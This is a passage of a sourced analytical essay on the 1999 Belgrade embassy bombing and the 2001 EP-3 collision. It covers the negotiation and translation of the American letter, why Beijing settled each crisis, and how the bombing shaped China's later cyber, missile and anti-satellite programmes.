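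In the fourth draft the Americans also asked to remove the plane by 7 May. This tied the fifth step of the plan to the second, and China sent the letter back. By then Jiang had made his "excuse me" remark in Chile. Strangers say this when they bump into each other, without deciding who was at fault. On 3 April, by contrast, he had wanted the United States to accept full responsibility.

On Sunday 8 April Powell said on American television that the United States was sorry about the pilot's death. He also told CBS that "serious damage is now starting to be done" to relations, according to Godwin's chapter in Scobell and Wortzel. That evening the Americans sent a fifth draft, which included "very sorry" and no longer mentioned a deadline for the plane. According to Tang, they also agreed to write that the EP-3 had entered "without permission", then asked for a few more changes, which led to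 the sixth draft.

The final letter has no such phrase and describes the entry and landing as lacking "verbal clearance". If Tang is right about the fifth draft, the Americans won an important change in the sixth, because entering without permission would have meant that the plane had broken a rule. The final wording allows for the crew's account that they asked for clearance and heard nothing back.

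Another dispute arose on 11 April, the day Prueher was due to deliver the letter. Godwin writes that the Chinese asked for a signed copy before the meeting and would not say when the crew could leave. They also wanted an American official to sign a "memorandum of transfer" that blamed the United States for the collision and misspelled some of the crew's names. Prueher thought they were trying to get the settlement without honoring the compromises they had made to reach it.

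He sent an unsigned copy and refused to meet Tang until he had assurances about the crew's release and the flight to collect them. He would accept the memorandum only if the Chinese corrected the names and removed the blame. His staff warned that he would leave with the letter if he found Chinese reporters in the room or anything else that might embarrass him. The meeting then went as the Americans had hoped.

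### What the letter conceded

Prueher (2001) expressed regret or sorrow three times in *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang*. He passed on Bush's and Powell's "sincere regret" over the missing pilot and aircraft. He asked Tang to tell the Chinese people and Wang's family that "we are very sorry for their loss". He also said he was "very sorry" that the entry into Chinese airspace and the landing "did not have verbal clearance".

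The first "very sorry" is a condolence, which a person can offer without having caused the death. The second concerns a missing formality, and in the sentence before it Prueher maintained that the crippled plane had followed international emergency procedures. He did not write "apologize", accept responsibility for the collision, offer compensation or promise to stop the flights, though he acknowledged that China intended to raise them at a meeting starting on 18 April.

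In response to Tang's three demands, the United States thanked China for looking after the crew but stopped short of an admission about the landing. It expressed sorrow for the pilot's death but did not apologise for the collision. Tang nevertheless claims in his memoirs, quoted by The Wire China, that the Americans had met "all our demands". Wu more accurately concludes that the Americans used words they had at first rejected, and that the Chinese accepted less than they had wanted.

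The letter also came from a lower-ranking official than the 1999 apology, which Clinton delivered himself. Prueher recalls that Powell did not much like the two "sorries" and suggested attributing them to "that stupid ambassador" instead of to himself or the president.

### Two translations

The American embassy and the Chinese media published different translations of the letter. The Los Angeles Times reports that the embassy translated "very sorry" as *feichang baoqian*, which is close to the English. The embassy may also have used *wanxi* in the sentence about Wang's family. State media used the grander-sounding *shenbiao qianyi*, "to express a profound apology", which the newspaper's expert called "flexible, fuzzy" and said could suggest that the speaker had reservations. Neither version contained *daoqian*, the word Jiang had used.

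Tang had told his ministry to have veteran experts translate the letter into Chinese and polish it. They concluded that "sorry" expresses an apology when one government says it to another. When Prueher handed over the letter, Tang replied that he had noted the two uses of "very sorry" and that China would release the crew because the United States had written "a letter of apology". Tang recalls that Prueher listened earnestly and did not argue.

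Prueher's silence was important because each government had to let the other describe the letter in its own way at home, though they did not have to agree on what it meant. In The Michigan Daily's *China accepts U.S. letter of regret* (2001), the *Washington Post* described the outcome as a matter of what the Americans chose to say and what the Chinese chose to hear. The Washington Times (2001) wrote that Bush had "stopped far short of the apology demanded by China". Each government could support its account by quoting the letter in a different language.

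Some of the confusion has lasted. Shen Dingli, who ran the foreign affairs office at Fudan University in 2001, told The Wire China 25 years later that the United States had deeply regretted "this collision". Prueher had expressed regret over the pilot and the aircraft but avoided expressing any over the collision itself. Shen also thought it helped that *baoqian* sounds like *daoqian*.

China's official media soon quoted people who found the letter inadequate, including a company manager who wanted American leaders to apologise on live television around the world. By printing such complaints, the government could show that it shared the public's anger while still accepting the letter.

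### Why did the word matter so much?

Peter Hays Gries, a political scientist who studies Chinese nationalism, emphasises face and the memory of national humiliation. Chinese schools and media teach that foreign powers bullied China from the 1840s until the Communists took over in 1949. On this view, an apology from a stronger country restores some of China's standing, and a refusal repeats the insult.

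The party also has a practical reason to care. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2001), the party's legitimacy rests on nationalism, and its leaders' worst nightmare is a Maoist nationalist who accuses them of kowtowing to the West. The commentary called "Down with the treasonous government!" the most shocking slogan posted in Beijing after the embassy bombing.

Concern for face helps to explain why China wanted a public text and why Tang put on a dark suit to receive it, but it doesn't distinguish China very clearly from the United States. Bush was facing criticism from conservatives in Congress and the press, and he had reasons not to be seen apologising for a collision he blamed on the Chinese pilot. Prueher describes diplomacy with China as "building ladders for them to climb down", but his letter also helped Bush end the standoff without losing face.

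Other writers point to culture. In The Dartmouth's *Prof. discusses official apologies* (2009), the linguist Lewis Glinert says that Chinese people expect an apology to be more formal and more sincere than Americans do. A stronger version of the argument is that Americans apologise only for doing wrong, while Chinese people also apologise for harm they did not mean to cause. If so, Washington took Beijing's request for a courtesy as a demand to admit wrongdoing.

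Chinese officials said that the EP-3 had caused the collision and that the United States must admit it. They never suggested that the Americans should apologise even if they were blameless. The Americans had also shown in 1999 that they would say "apologize" when they thought they were at fault. In 2001 the negotiators understood each other well. The talks were in English, which Zhou spoke fluently, and the two sides argued for days over single words because both knew what those words implied.

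*Apologizing to China* (Glinert, 2010) gives more weight to negotiation. It draws on off-the-record interviews with American officials involved in the two crises and describes their apologies as "elastic". The interviews are better evidence of how Americans handled the wording than of what the Chinese expected from it.

The third explanation is that the two governments were bargaining over blame. If the United States had caused the collision, it owed China compensation and would find it harder to defend the flights. The introduction to the English translation of Tang's memoir similarly says that an apology might have implied that further spying of this kind was improper. Godwin says the Americans wanted a letter that was factually accurate, did not apologise for anything related to the collision and left Bush free to conduct relations with China as he chose.

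Washington's view of who was to blame best explains its response to both crises. It apologised for the bombing, which it accepted was its fault, but would not apologise for the collision because it did not think it was responsible. Blame explains less about China's behaviour. China's leaders would have liked Washington to accept the blame, but they were willing to settle for words that they could translate as an apology. They freed the crew in return for a letter that conceded nothing about which plane had hit the other.

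## How did Beijing press Washington, and why did it settle?

China gained little from pressing the United States in either crisis. In 1999 it suspended talks, threatened to obstruct a UN settlement in Kosovo and hoped for better terms of entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO), but it mainly obtained an apology that Washington was already willing to give. In 2001 it held 24 Americans and their aircraft, released the crew in return for a letter and learned something about how the US Navy listened to Chinese forces.

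### Suspended talks in 1999

China's leaders suspended the human rights dialogue and the consultations on weapons proliferation, which mattered more to Washington than to them. Those talks dealt largely with American complaints about China, and Godwin, in his chapter in Scobell and Wortzel, puts both subjects near the top of Washington's list of grievances. Suspending the talks therefore let Beijing show its anger while giving up little.

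Wu says the suspensions were meant to push Washington into a better response. China announced them on 10 May, and Clinton apologised in public later that day. The suspensions may have hurried him a little, but he had already apologised in his letter to Jiang the day before.

The suspensions also lasted long after the apology. Kurt Campbell, a senior Pentagon official, went to Beijing in November 1999 to reopen military contacts, and regular defence talks restarted in January 2000. Clinton and Jiang did not agree to reopen the human rights dialogue until November 2000, eighteen months after the bombing. The delay brought China no better explanation of the bombing and no heavier penalties for those responsible. By then Beijing was probably just content to avoid discussing human rights.

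### The threat over Kosovo

On 10 May Jiang told the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, that the Security Council, where China had a veto, could not discuss any Kosovo plan while NATO kept bombing. Albright answered the same day that the bombing would continue until President Milosevic met all of NATO's demands, and Pickering predicted that China would not veto a peace settlement. Russia had called the embassy bombing barbaric, but according to Weiss it sent an envoy to tell Beijing that the incident should not derail the Kosovo negotiations.

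Pickering was right. In June China abstained, and the Council approved an international force for Kosovo. Weiss treats this as a softening of China's position. Beijing could say that NATO had met Jiang's demand by suspending its air strikes before the vote, but NATO stopped because Milosevic had accepted terms. A veto would have set China against Russia, its most important partner on the issue. It would also have left NATO in Kosovo without UN authority, and Beijing had objected from the start to NATO acting without it.

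China had asked the Security Council to condemn NATO. It got a smaller concession on 14 May, when the members observed a minute's silence for the dead and expressed "profound regrets" without condemning NATO.

### Hopes of better trade terms

China did not include the WTO talks in its announcement of 10 May. One of its negotiators said that day that the talks would probably continue, but that nobody should expect Chinese concessions. A diplomat in Beijing said China's leaders hoped their "moral high ground" would help them in the negotiations.

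American officials rejected this immediately. Charlene Barshefsky, the US trade representative, said on 12 May, "Negotiations don't involve guilt." About a week later she said new talks would start from what China had offered in April and go further. On 26 May China's negotiator, Long Yongtu, replied that China could survive without the WTO and would not resume talks until Washington had fully explained the bombing.

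The next day Stanley Roth warned in the Senate against using the crisis to win concessions. A Chinese scholar who had researched the crisis told Weiss that China's leaders took the warning as a threat to hold up the country's WTO entry if they overreacted. In the scholar's view, they kept the WTO talks separate from the talks on the bombing so that Washington could not use trade to weaken their position on the bombing.

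Clinton and Jiang reopened the trade talks in September, and the two sides reached agreement on 15 November. Weiss cites Susan Shirk's judgement that the United States got "somewhat worse terms", which is the best evidence that China gained anything on trade. But Clinton had regretted rejecting the April offer well before the bombing. He had telephoned Zhu Rongji, who was about to leave New York, to ask whether they could still save the deal, so Zhu's negotiators already knew how much Clinton wanted an agreement.

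### Playing for time

Beijing also stalled. Pickering was ready to travel in late May or early June, but the Chinese put him off until mid-June, saying the public was still too angry. Jiang left the capital before Pickering arrived, presumably to avoid meeting him.

Godwin sees the same "asymmetric" Chinese strategy in both crises. The Americans wanted a quick end, so the Chinese dragged out the talks. This made China look strong and Washington look like a petitioner, and it produced more public expressions of regret. The strategy also required Beijing to stop before it seriously damaged relations. On 12 June 1999, a few days before Pickering's visit, Qian Qichen said China did not want a confrontation with the United States.

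Godwin infers this plan from China's behaviour, but slow decision-making could also explain some of the delays. He points out that the strategy depended on Washington admitting its error at once in 1999 and on China holding the crew and aircraft in 2001. He thinks Beijing would have found delay much harder to exploit without such advantages.

### Holding the crew

Holding the EP-3's crew gave China much more bargaining power than suspending talks had. Chinese officers questioned the pilot, Shane Osborn, and the rest of his flight crew every day. According to The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017), the officers told Osborn the Americans would go to prison indefinitely unless he let them question the 18 members of the intelligence team too. They eventually questioned the team, but Osborn says nobody told them anything substantial.

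Detaining the crew harmed China's relations with Washington. Henry Hyde, chairman of the House International Relations Committee, used the word "hostage". According to Wu, six congressional delegations cancelled visits to China, the Bush administration ordered officials to stop socialising with their Chinese counterparts, and the crew's relatives tied yellow ribbons to trees on Capitol Hill. This time Washington cut military ties, and regular defence talks did not resume until December 2002.

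Wu thinks China should have released the crew early and kept only the aircraft while the two sides negotiated. That would have avoided much of the hostility, but China would probably not have received the letter. Washington became less generous once the crew was home, offering only a small fraction of what China billed it.

Bush and Powell's warnings that the whole relationship was at risk may have confirmed a Chinese decision to settle, but they probably did not cause it. An unnamed White House official said afterwards that China gave way only after the warnings, which does not fit the dates very well. Powell gave his warning on 8 April and Bush repeated it on 9 April, but Jiang had already compared the collision to an everyday accident on 7 April. By 9 April in Beijing, the US embassy thought a settlement was near. According to Godwin, Chinese negotiators also became tougher in the days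 after the warnings.

### The surveillance flights and the aircraft

China demanded an end to the surveillance flights, but the United States only suspended them while it negotiated for the crew. On 13 April, the day after the crew left Hainan, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage said on television that Americans had a right to fly in international airspace and that several Asian countries, including China, flew reconnaissance missions there too. The United States resumed the flights on 7 May.

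When the two sides met in Beijing on 18 April, the Chinese delegates repeated their version of the collision and did not mention returning the plane. Peter Verga, the Pentagon official who led the American team, threatened to walk out. Prueher appealed to Zhou Wenzhong, and the Chinese agreed to discuss the aircraft the next day. After that, China had almost no penalty left to impose except making the Americans take their plane home in pieces.

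Washington had demanded that China stay out of the aircraft, while China claimed a right to inspect it as part of its investigation. The law did not clearly favour either side. The Congressional Research Service, quoted by Wu, said it "appears uncertain" whether a state aircraft that lands in distress is immune from examination.

### What China learned from the EP-3

China had the aircraft for three months. The most detailed account of what it could have learned is a July 2001 damage assessment by the U.S. Navy and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The assessment was secret until The Intercept obtained it from documents taken by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to CBS News, another Navy report found no fault with the crew but did not assess the damage from lost secrets.

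The crew threw codebooks and two laptops out of an emergency hatch. They had no shredder, and their fire axe was too blunt to be much use, so they tore up papers by hand, stamped on laptops and bent them across a chair. They broke the screens and controls of the listening equipment but left the tuners and signal processors, which were the most important parts. Investigators concluded that the crew had had enough time to throw everything sensitive overboard. The investigators mainly blamed poor training, since only one crew member had ever taken part in an in-flight destruction drill.

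| What was at risk | Damage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical methods of intercepting Chinese signals | Medium: significant, but recoverable with a concerted effort | Computers, software and technical manuals stayed on board |
| Overall American ability to intercept Chinese signals | Low | The losses did not extend to satellites or clandestine collection |
| American codes and coding machines | Low | The military replaced all but one of the keys within 15 hours |

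The exception was a GPS key with 250,000 users worldwide, which took nearly two weeks to replace.

Two portable computers on the aircraft held the most sensitive software. One processed the signals that pass between command centres and weapons such as radars, missile batteries and fighters. This computer contained details of more than two dozen of these systems, belonging to China, North Korea, Russia, Vietnam and American allies. The aircraft also carried instructions that named intelligence targets in six Asian countries, and personal details of several dozen intelligence employees. China could learn from the material that the Americans could pick up and locate signals associated with its submarines.

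The Intercept calls the losses substantial but not catastrophic. The Americans were lucky that Osborn's plane was two weeks away from an equipment upgrade and much of what it carried was old.

The U.S. Navy and NSA team based its ratings on the worst case, in which China recovered everything and made full use of it. By July 2001 the United States had detected no resulting change in the communications of China or any other country. The team expected that it might take several years to judge how China had used the material, so the lack of change doesn't show that China learned little. China could return the crew and the plane and still keep whatever it had learned.

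There is little sign that China prolonged the standoff to study the aircraft. Wu says that on the first evening the government was still investigating the EP-3's mission and what intelligence it might have collected, so the inspection may have slowed Beijing's first response. But two days later, the leaders set terms for releasing the crew that did not depend on what the technicians found.

### The hackers

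Private hackers joined both disputes. In May 1999 Chinese hackers defaced American government websites, including that of the US embassy in Beijing. After the 2001 collision, American hackers defaced Chinese sites, and Chinese groups organised a campaign against American ones for the first week of May. They discussed it so openly that an FBI centre warned network administrators on 26 April. Most attacks on both sides replaced home pages with slogans or tried to overload websites, and did little lasting damage.

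No good public evidence shows that the Chinese government directed these attacks. It very probably knew about the 2001 campaign in advance, since the organisers recruited openly online. It was also stopping street protests at the time but did not stop the hackers, which suggests that it tolerated them. That would fit its policy of letting people express their anger online. The campaign took place about three weeks after the crew went home, too late to influence the American letter.

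### No sign of military retaliation

None of the main accounts reports Chinese military retaliation in either crisis. Wu says that neither led to military hostilities. Godwin and Weiss describe protests, suspended talks and hard bargaining, but no Chinese attack or show of force against the United States. The political scientist Kai He, in *China's foreign policy crises after the Cold War*, describes China's pressure in 1999 as only diplomatic. A covert response is possible, but these accounts contain no hint of one.

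### Did China need American trade too much?

Godwin argues that Jiang wanted to preserve relations in 1999 because China needed American trade, technology and investment for its economic development. China's leaders had faced a similar choice weeks earlier, when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia just before Zhu's trip to the United States. According to a Chinese account that Godwin cites, the Politburo decided that the benefits of a working relationship and WTO membership outweighed the drawbacks. It let Zhu go and agreed to criticise Washington more. After the embassy bombing, China again criticised Washington harshly while continuing to do business with it.

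This priority rested on Deng Xiaoping's 1985 declaration that the major powers were chiefly concerned with peace and economic development, which meant China could concentrate on growth and avoid confrontation. By the late 1990s some Chinese analysts had come to think American behaviour had proved him wrong. They could point to interventions in Panama, Haiti, Somalia and Bosnia, stronger American alliances in Europe and Asia, and now the Kosovo war.

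The embassy bombing strengthened their case, but Jiang did not adopt it. In his speech of 13 May he accused the United States of hegemonism, then said China's "central task" was still to build up its strength, which required "opening wider to the outside world". Later that year the leadership reaffirmed Deng's judgement but took a darker view of American power.

If trade explains why Beijing settled, a China less dependent on American markets and technology would hold out longer, demand more and retaliate economically. It would do the same if its leaders decided that peace and development no longer define the age, because they would have less reason to sacrifice other aims for growth. Neither change would necessarily lead China to use force, but both would remove a reason for restraint.

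### Was China too weak to do more?

Godwin's other explanation is that China lacked the power for a sustained confrontation. Its options in 1999 were poor. The bomber had flown from Missouri to Belgrade, and China's conventional forces could reach neither place. Attacking American forces in Asia would have risked a war that China would probably have lost.

China's military weakness explains less of its restraint in 2001, because the collision happened near its coast, where the PLA could have harassed other American ships and aircraft without starting a major war. China's leaders had little motive to retaliate because they had judged the collision an accident and were looking for a way to settle it.

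China had also used military pressure when it was even weaker. In 1995 and 1996 it held exercises and fired missiles near Taiwan after the United States let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit his old university. Wu notes that Beijing announced the dates and locations of the exercises in advance and privately assured Washington that they would stay within limits. American power probably encouraged that caution, but it did not prevent the launches.

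Greater strength gives China's leaders more options, but they would still need a reason to use force, and in 2001 they did not think they had one. If weakness was the main reason for their restraint, a stronger China should be readier to retaliate by force, especially close to home, where its disadvantage would shrink first.

### Did fear of disorder force a settlement?

Fear of disorder better explains why China's leaders ended the 1999 protests than why they settled with Washington. Public anger gave them a reason to end the dispute before crowds turned on the party. But it also made compromise dangerous, because a settlement that looked weak could provoke the same crowds. According to Godwin, Jiang's hardest problem in 1999 was to look tough enough for his critics without giving up the benefits of good relations with Washington.

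The timing also counts against this explanation. Fear should have produced a faster settlement in 1999, when the danger at home was greater, than in 2001. But the leaders kept Pickering waiting for weeks after the 1999 protests ended, while in 2001 they released the crew in 11 days without facing any large protests.

The explanation does not clearly predict how a government that controls its public more firmly would act. Such a government could prolong a dispute more safely because it would have less to fear from crowds, but it could also accept an unpopular compromise more easily.

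### Was it Jiang's own policy?

Jiang wanted a stable long-term relationship with Washington, and in 2001 he overruled suggestions of a dramatic public stand. He did not expect it to be a friendly relationship. A few days before the collision, he told the *Washington Post* that he had no "naïve or romantic view" of the partnership Clinton had proposed, which he thought had always involved struggle. But he thought Bush's talk of competition left room for cooperation.

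In June 1999, as Ambassador Sasser prepared to leave Beijing, Jiang, Zhu and the defence minister each received him separately. Sasser took this as a sign that they wanted to return to more normal relations. China had rejected Pickering's explanation of the bombing only about two weeks earlier, so its leaders were able to continue that dispute while repairing the rest of the relationship.

Of the four explanations, Jiang's policy fits the two settlements best, because it accounts for both China's tough language and the limits on its actions. But it is hard to separate from the trade explanation, since Jiang valued the relationship largely because China needed what the United States could supply. Another leader with the same needs might have acted much as he did.

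If this explanation is right, China would settle more slowly under a leader who cared less about relations with Washington, even if trade and military power had not changed. It would also settle more slowly if relations were already so bad that a long dispute could do little further damage.

### Kai He's account of political survival

Jiang also led China during the Taiwan crisis of 1995 and 1996, when China was poorer, weaker and no less interested in trade. These conditions can't explain why Beijing fired missiles then but only suspended talks in 1999 and bargained over a letter in 2001. Kai He tries to explain the difference by how secure China's top leaders felt.

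Kai He begins with prospect theory, the psychological finding that people take more risks when they expect a loss than when they expect a gain. He assumes that Chinese leaders want above all to stay in power. A crisis looks more threatening to them if it is severe, if their authority at home is weak and if foreign pressure is strong. Leaders who expect their position to weaken would risk escalation, while those who feel secure would try to calm the crisis.

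Kai He sorts China's behaviour into four types, from the most cautious to the most risky:

- Full accommodation: in 1993 China let inspectors search the *Yinhe*, a Chinese ship that the United States accused of carrying materials for chemical weapons to Iran.
- Conditional accommodation: in 2001 it released the EP-3's crew in return for a vague letter.
- Diplomatic coercion: in 1999 it cut off diplomatic and military contacts.
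- Military coercion: in 1995 and 1996 it fired missiles near Taiwan.

The model fits 1999 quite well, because the attack was severe and Jiang and Zhu were already under criticism at home. It fits 2001 less well. American pressure was stronger then, with a hostile new president and destroyers near Hainan, and on its own that should have made Jiang more willing to take risks. The model can explain why China made concessions only if the milder incident and Jiang's firmer authority outweighed that pressure. Both factors are hard to measure without looking at how the crisis ended.

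He also criticises Weiss unfairly. He argues that rational leaders with fixed interests should have responded the same way to both crises, because both involved Chinese deaths and a violation of sovereignty. But in Weiss's account, the leaders respond differently because they expect different things from Washington, which doesn't require their interests to change.

If Kai He is right, greater wealth and military power would not by themselves make China more likely to escalate. A powerful China with a secure leader might still settle a minor incident quickly. The most dangerous combination would be a severe attack, strong foreign pressure and a leader who feared losing his position if he backed down.

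## What did China do once each crisis was over?

China did not retaliate by force in 1999 or 2001, but the embassy bombing had a slower effect on its military. Jiang ordered the PLA to find new ways to pressure the United States, and over the following years China built up offensive cyber forces and tested an anti-satellite weapon. China was already rearming before the bombing, so it is hard to say how much of this the bombing caused.

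### The search for leverage

The political scientist Fiona Cunningham makes the fullest case for a link in her book *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025). She starts from a problem every nuclear-armed state faces, which is how to threaten another nuclear power without starting a nuclear war. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, she said most states either build conventional forces that can win outright, as the United States has, or threaten to use nuclear weapons first, as Pakistan and Russia do.

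Neither option suited China. It had promised in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. According to *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham*, Zhu Guangya, a nuclear scientist who advised the PLA, doubted that threatening to do so would work against a nuclear-armed opponent. Catching up with American conventional forces would take decades, and Zhang Wannian, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, warned that the PLA was weak and short of money.

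Cunningham calls China's solution "strategic substitution". China would threaten the United States with precise conventional missiles, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons, and keep its nuclear weapons for retaliation. Washington would then have to put up with the damage, fight on with conventional forces or be the first to use a nuclear weapon. She thinks these weapons suit the purpose for three reasons:

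- They can do large-scale damage that is hard to defend against.
- Using them crosses a line that both sides recognise in a limited war.
- They are entangled with nuclear forces. The same missiles can carry nuclear warheads, for example, and a cyberattack might disable systems that control them.

The entanglement makes the threat more frightening, but it also means that China could start the nuclear war it is trying to avoid.

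In her theory, leaders look for such weapons after a crisis exposes a "leverage deficit", meaning that in the next dispute they would have to choose between a humiliating concession and a war they would probably lose. Otherwise, they carry on with their existing plans. She identifies two such crises, the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 and the embassy bombing. She does not include the 2001 collision, which fits her theory, since China had plenty of leverage while it held the American crew.

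In Cunningham's account, Jiang told the PLA in 1999 to search urgently for more leverage, and Zhang Wannian passed the instruction on. Fu Quanyou, the chief of the general staff, told officers that China needed a way to "win from a position of inferiority". Small groups of officers studied the Kosovo war and drew up recommendations, which eventually reached Jiang. He had no strong views about which weapons to buy, so the PLA largely made the choice.

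### Which weapons followed the bombing?

| Weapons | When China decided to pursue them | Connection with the bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional missiles | December 1995 | None at first, since the decision came during the Taiwan crisis |
| Offensive cyber forces | After May 1999 | Strong |
| Anti-satellite weapons | Early 2000s, with a test in 2007 | Plausible, but less direct |

The missile force began partly by chance. China had developed short-range missiles to sell in the Middle East, but the United States pressed it to cancel the sales. The PLA's missile troops, who had operated only nuclear weapons until then, feared that they would have no part in a small war and asked for the unsold missiles. By January 1996, China had finished a five-year military plan that invested heavily in these missiles. Cunningham told ChinaTalk that China held a series of meetings after the bombing and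 concluded that even a very large missile force would not be enough.

Her best evidence is China's development of cyber weapons. The PLA had studied what it called "computer virus weapons" since the 1991 Gulf War without seriously pursuing them. During the Kosovo war, Serbian militias defaced NATO web pages. The defacements did little harm but showed Chinese officers how quickly and cheaply a weak country could cause trouble for a strong one. After the bombing, units across the PLA took up cyber operations with little coordination. China's leaders began to worry around 2010, because China now also depended on computer networks and could expect retaliation for attacks its leaders had not authorised. They brought the cyber units under much tighter control in 2014 and 2015.

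Jiang made his decision on anti-satellite weapons several years after the bombing, so other events had more time to influence it. But the reasoning is the same. Chinese military writers argued that a threat to satellites was more credible than a nuclear threat because it was aimed at military targets and would not directly kill anyone.

Cunningham draws on hundreds of Chinese-language sources, including biographies and chronologies of senior officers, and on interviews with more than 50 Chinese experts. This evidence is much more reliable than the guesses about Chinese motives that circulated in 1999. But official biographies tend to make their subjects look decisive, and she accepts that nobody can know for certain what the leaders were thinking.

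### The 995 Project

China also set up a weapons programme called the 995 Project, a name said to refer to the fifth month of 1999. Cheung (2023), in *Priorities, Policies, and Budgets for China's Defense Modernization*, told a US congressional commission that China responded to the embassy bombing by creating the committee of senior officials that runs the project. The committee oversees major weapons, especially those meant for strategic deterrence, and has its own five-year plans. In 2023 Cheung still ranked it first among the bodies that decide what China's armed forces will need.

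Cheung, who has studied China's defence industry for decades, cites no document for his account of the committee's origin. The name supports that account, but a government can name a programme after an outrage even if it would have started the programme anyway.

There is no public figure for the 995 Project's cost. China's published defence budget leaves out most weapons research, and Cheung says the project's money comes from elsewhere in the government's accounts. He cites a 2011 study that gives an idea of how much is hidden. It found that 71 central agencies accounted for 44 per cent of the central government's spending on science and technology. Eight security-related agencies disclosed nothing and presumably spent the other 56 per cent, about 110 billion yuan ($17 billion), which was equivalent to 18 per cent of the official defence budget.

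Hong Kong newspapers also reported that on New Year's Eve 1999 Jiang urged an enlarged meeting of the Central Military Commission to give him "Assassins' Maces" to defeat Taiwan, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PLA's High-Tech Future*. The Chinese term, *shashoujian*, means a trump card that lets a weaker fighter beat a stronger one. Bruzdzinski's *Demystifying Shashoujian* found the term in Chinese military writing from 1995, more often by 1999, and found signs of a formal secret programme in 2000.

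These dates fit an acceleration after the bombing. The reported aim of victory over Taiwan is consistent with Cunningham's account that Jiang wanted weapons that would make it too dangerous for the United States to intervene there. The bombing showed China's leaders how little they could do to the United States, and this weakness would matter most in a war over Taiwan.

### Would China have built them anyway?

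Many accounts of China's military rise begin before 1999. HCSS (2021), a Dutch think tank, starts in 1996, when the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan and China could do nothing about it. The Strategy Bridge's *Not a “New Era”* traces China's "carrier killer" missiles partly to that deployment. Cunningham dates the first decision to build a conventional missile force to December 1995, before the carriers arrived in March 1996, so they can't have prompted it. But they probably made China's leaders want longer-range missiles.

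The Gulf War had already persuaded China to modernise. The PLA held emergency study sessions in 1991 on American cruise missiles and stealth bombers, and planned to catch up within two decades, according to the South China Morning Post. The newspaper reported during the Kosovo war that the weapons used there had convinced the Central Military Commission to spend more on research. CNA, an American research organisation, describes a fierce debate in China about foreign and defence policy that ran from March 1999 until at least September. It says the immediate cause was NATO's intervention in Kosovo, which began six weeks before the embassy bombing.

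China's defence budget doesn't show a clear break after the bombing. The South China Morning Post's *How the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing by US was a 'wake-up' call* (2024) reports more than a decade of double-digit increases from 1999, but Cheung's *Keeping Up with the Jundui* (2019) dates the start of such increases to the early 1990s. Yue Gang, a retired PLA colonel, told the newspaper that military spending fell to a low of 1.03 per cent of GDP in 1997. Spending could have grown at double-digit rates and still fallen as a share of GDP if the economy was growing faster. The economy kept growing after 1999, so the government could have spent much more on weapons without any new sense of threat.

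The leaders also refused to put defence first. A Pentagon report from 2000, published online by the USC U.S.-China Institute, says some officials wanted to raise its priority after the Kosovo war and the bombing. But at their summer retreat at Beidaihe in August 1999, the senior leaders reaffirmed that economic growth, science and resources came first. This fits Cunningham's account quite well, because leaders who want more leverage but won't slow the economy will look for weapons they can get quickly and cheaply.

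In *How China’s Defense Innovation System Is Advancing the Country’s Military Technological Rise*, Cheung (2018) lists the bombing alongside the Gulf War and the tensions over Taiwan as threats that pushed the defence industry to innovate. *The Logic of Strategic Substitution*, Kania's (2025) review of Cunningham's book, adds another influence, the belief that information technology was about to transform warfare.

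The bombing and the Kosovo war are the hardest causes to separate, because they happened together and the PLA studied both. Cunningham can argue that watching the US win a war was not enough to make the PLA build cyber forces, since the Gulf War also impressed it but did not have that effect. But in Kosovo, NATO intervened in another country's internal conflict without UN approval, which looked far more like a future war over Taiwan than the Gulf War did. The Kosovo war might therefore have led Jiang to seek leverage even without the embassy bombing.

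The bombing probably brought forward the decision to build cyber forces and gave weapons programmes a powerful patron in Jiang. It may also have contributed to the anti-satellite programme. Even without the bombing, China would very likely have built its missile force and modernised the rest of the PLA. Yue similarly says that the humiliation "greatly accelerated the reforms", which China had begun after the Gulf War.

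### Interceptions and rules after 2001

The collision did not lead to a comparable search for weapons, and both the American flights and the Chinese interceptions continued. ASPI reports that interceptions of foreign aircraft have become more frequent and more dangerous in recent years. Chinese fighters fly across the nose of slower planes or release flares near them. In May 2022, one released chaff, the metal strips that confuse radar, into the engine of an Australian patrol plane, which managed to return to the Philippines.

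In 2014 China and the United States signed a memorandum on rules for safe behaviour when their forces meet at sea or in the air, and a year later they added an annex on encounters between aircraft. The rules are not legally binding, and they leave open whether the United States may fly surveillance missions over China's exclusive economic zone, which was the underlying dispute in 2001.

China has also improved its system for handling crises. It agreed to a hotline between the two defence ministries in 2008 and created a National Security Commission under Xi Jinping in 2013. But ASPI expects China to leave hotlines unanswered again in a serious incident, because Xi would want to meet his advisers and plan the next steps before anyone answered. The American embassy's calls went unanswered in 2001 for much the same reason.

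### What Chinese analysts thought their government should learn

Zhang Tuosheng, the analyst who described the leaders' guidelines of April 2001, later wrote a history of China's crises since 1949, which CSIS published in English as *Research on China's Behavior in International Military Security Crises*. He thinks China has become much better at managing crises since the Cold War. But he warns that accidental shots could start a conflict even in near crises ("quasi-crises"), and that the danger rises sharply if one side misjudges what kind of crisis it is in.

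He compares two earlier wars to show what he thinks prevents this. In 1950 China and the United States had no diplomatic relations, Washington ignored a series of Chinese warnings, and the two countries fought in Korea. In 1965 China sent more precise messages about Vietnam through several channels, saying that it would not provoke a war with the United States and would not send troops to the south if American forces stayed below the 17th parallel. The Americans never invaded North Vietnam by land, and they banned their military aircraft from flying combat missions into China.

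The lesson is that each side should tell the other its limits early and in private. China did this only partly in 2001. Its diplomats said the collision should not damage relations, but for several days the Americans did not know that an apology alone would free the crew.

Wu faults both governments for their handling of the two disputes. He observes that each tends to apply pressure in a crisis to win concessions, which only escalates the crisis. As a counterexample, he cites 1996, when Joseph Prueher, then the American commander in the Pacific, helped block a proposal to send American carriers through the Taiwan Strait because it was needlessly provocative. Wu wants the two governments to discuss crisis management in quiet times so that each can interpret the other's behaviour correctly.

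Neither Zhang nor Wu, who both specialize in crisis management, concludes that China should have hit back harder. But the officers who were studying how to beat a stronger enemy drew a different lesson from the same events.

### How China remembers the bombing

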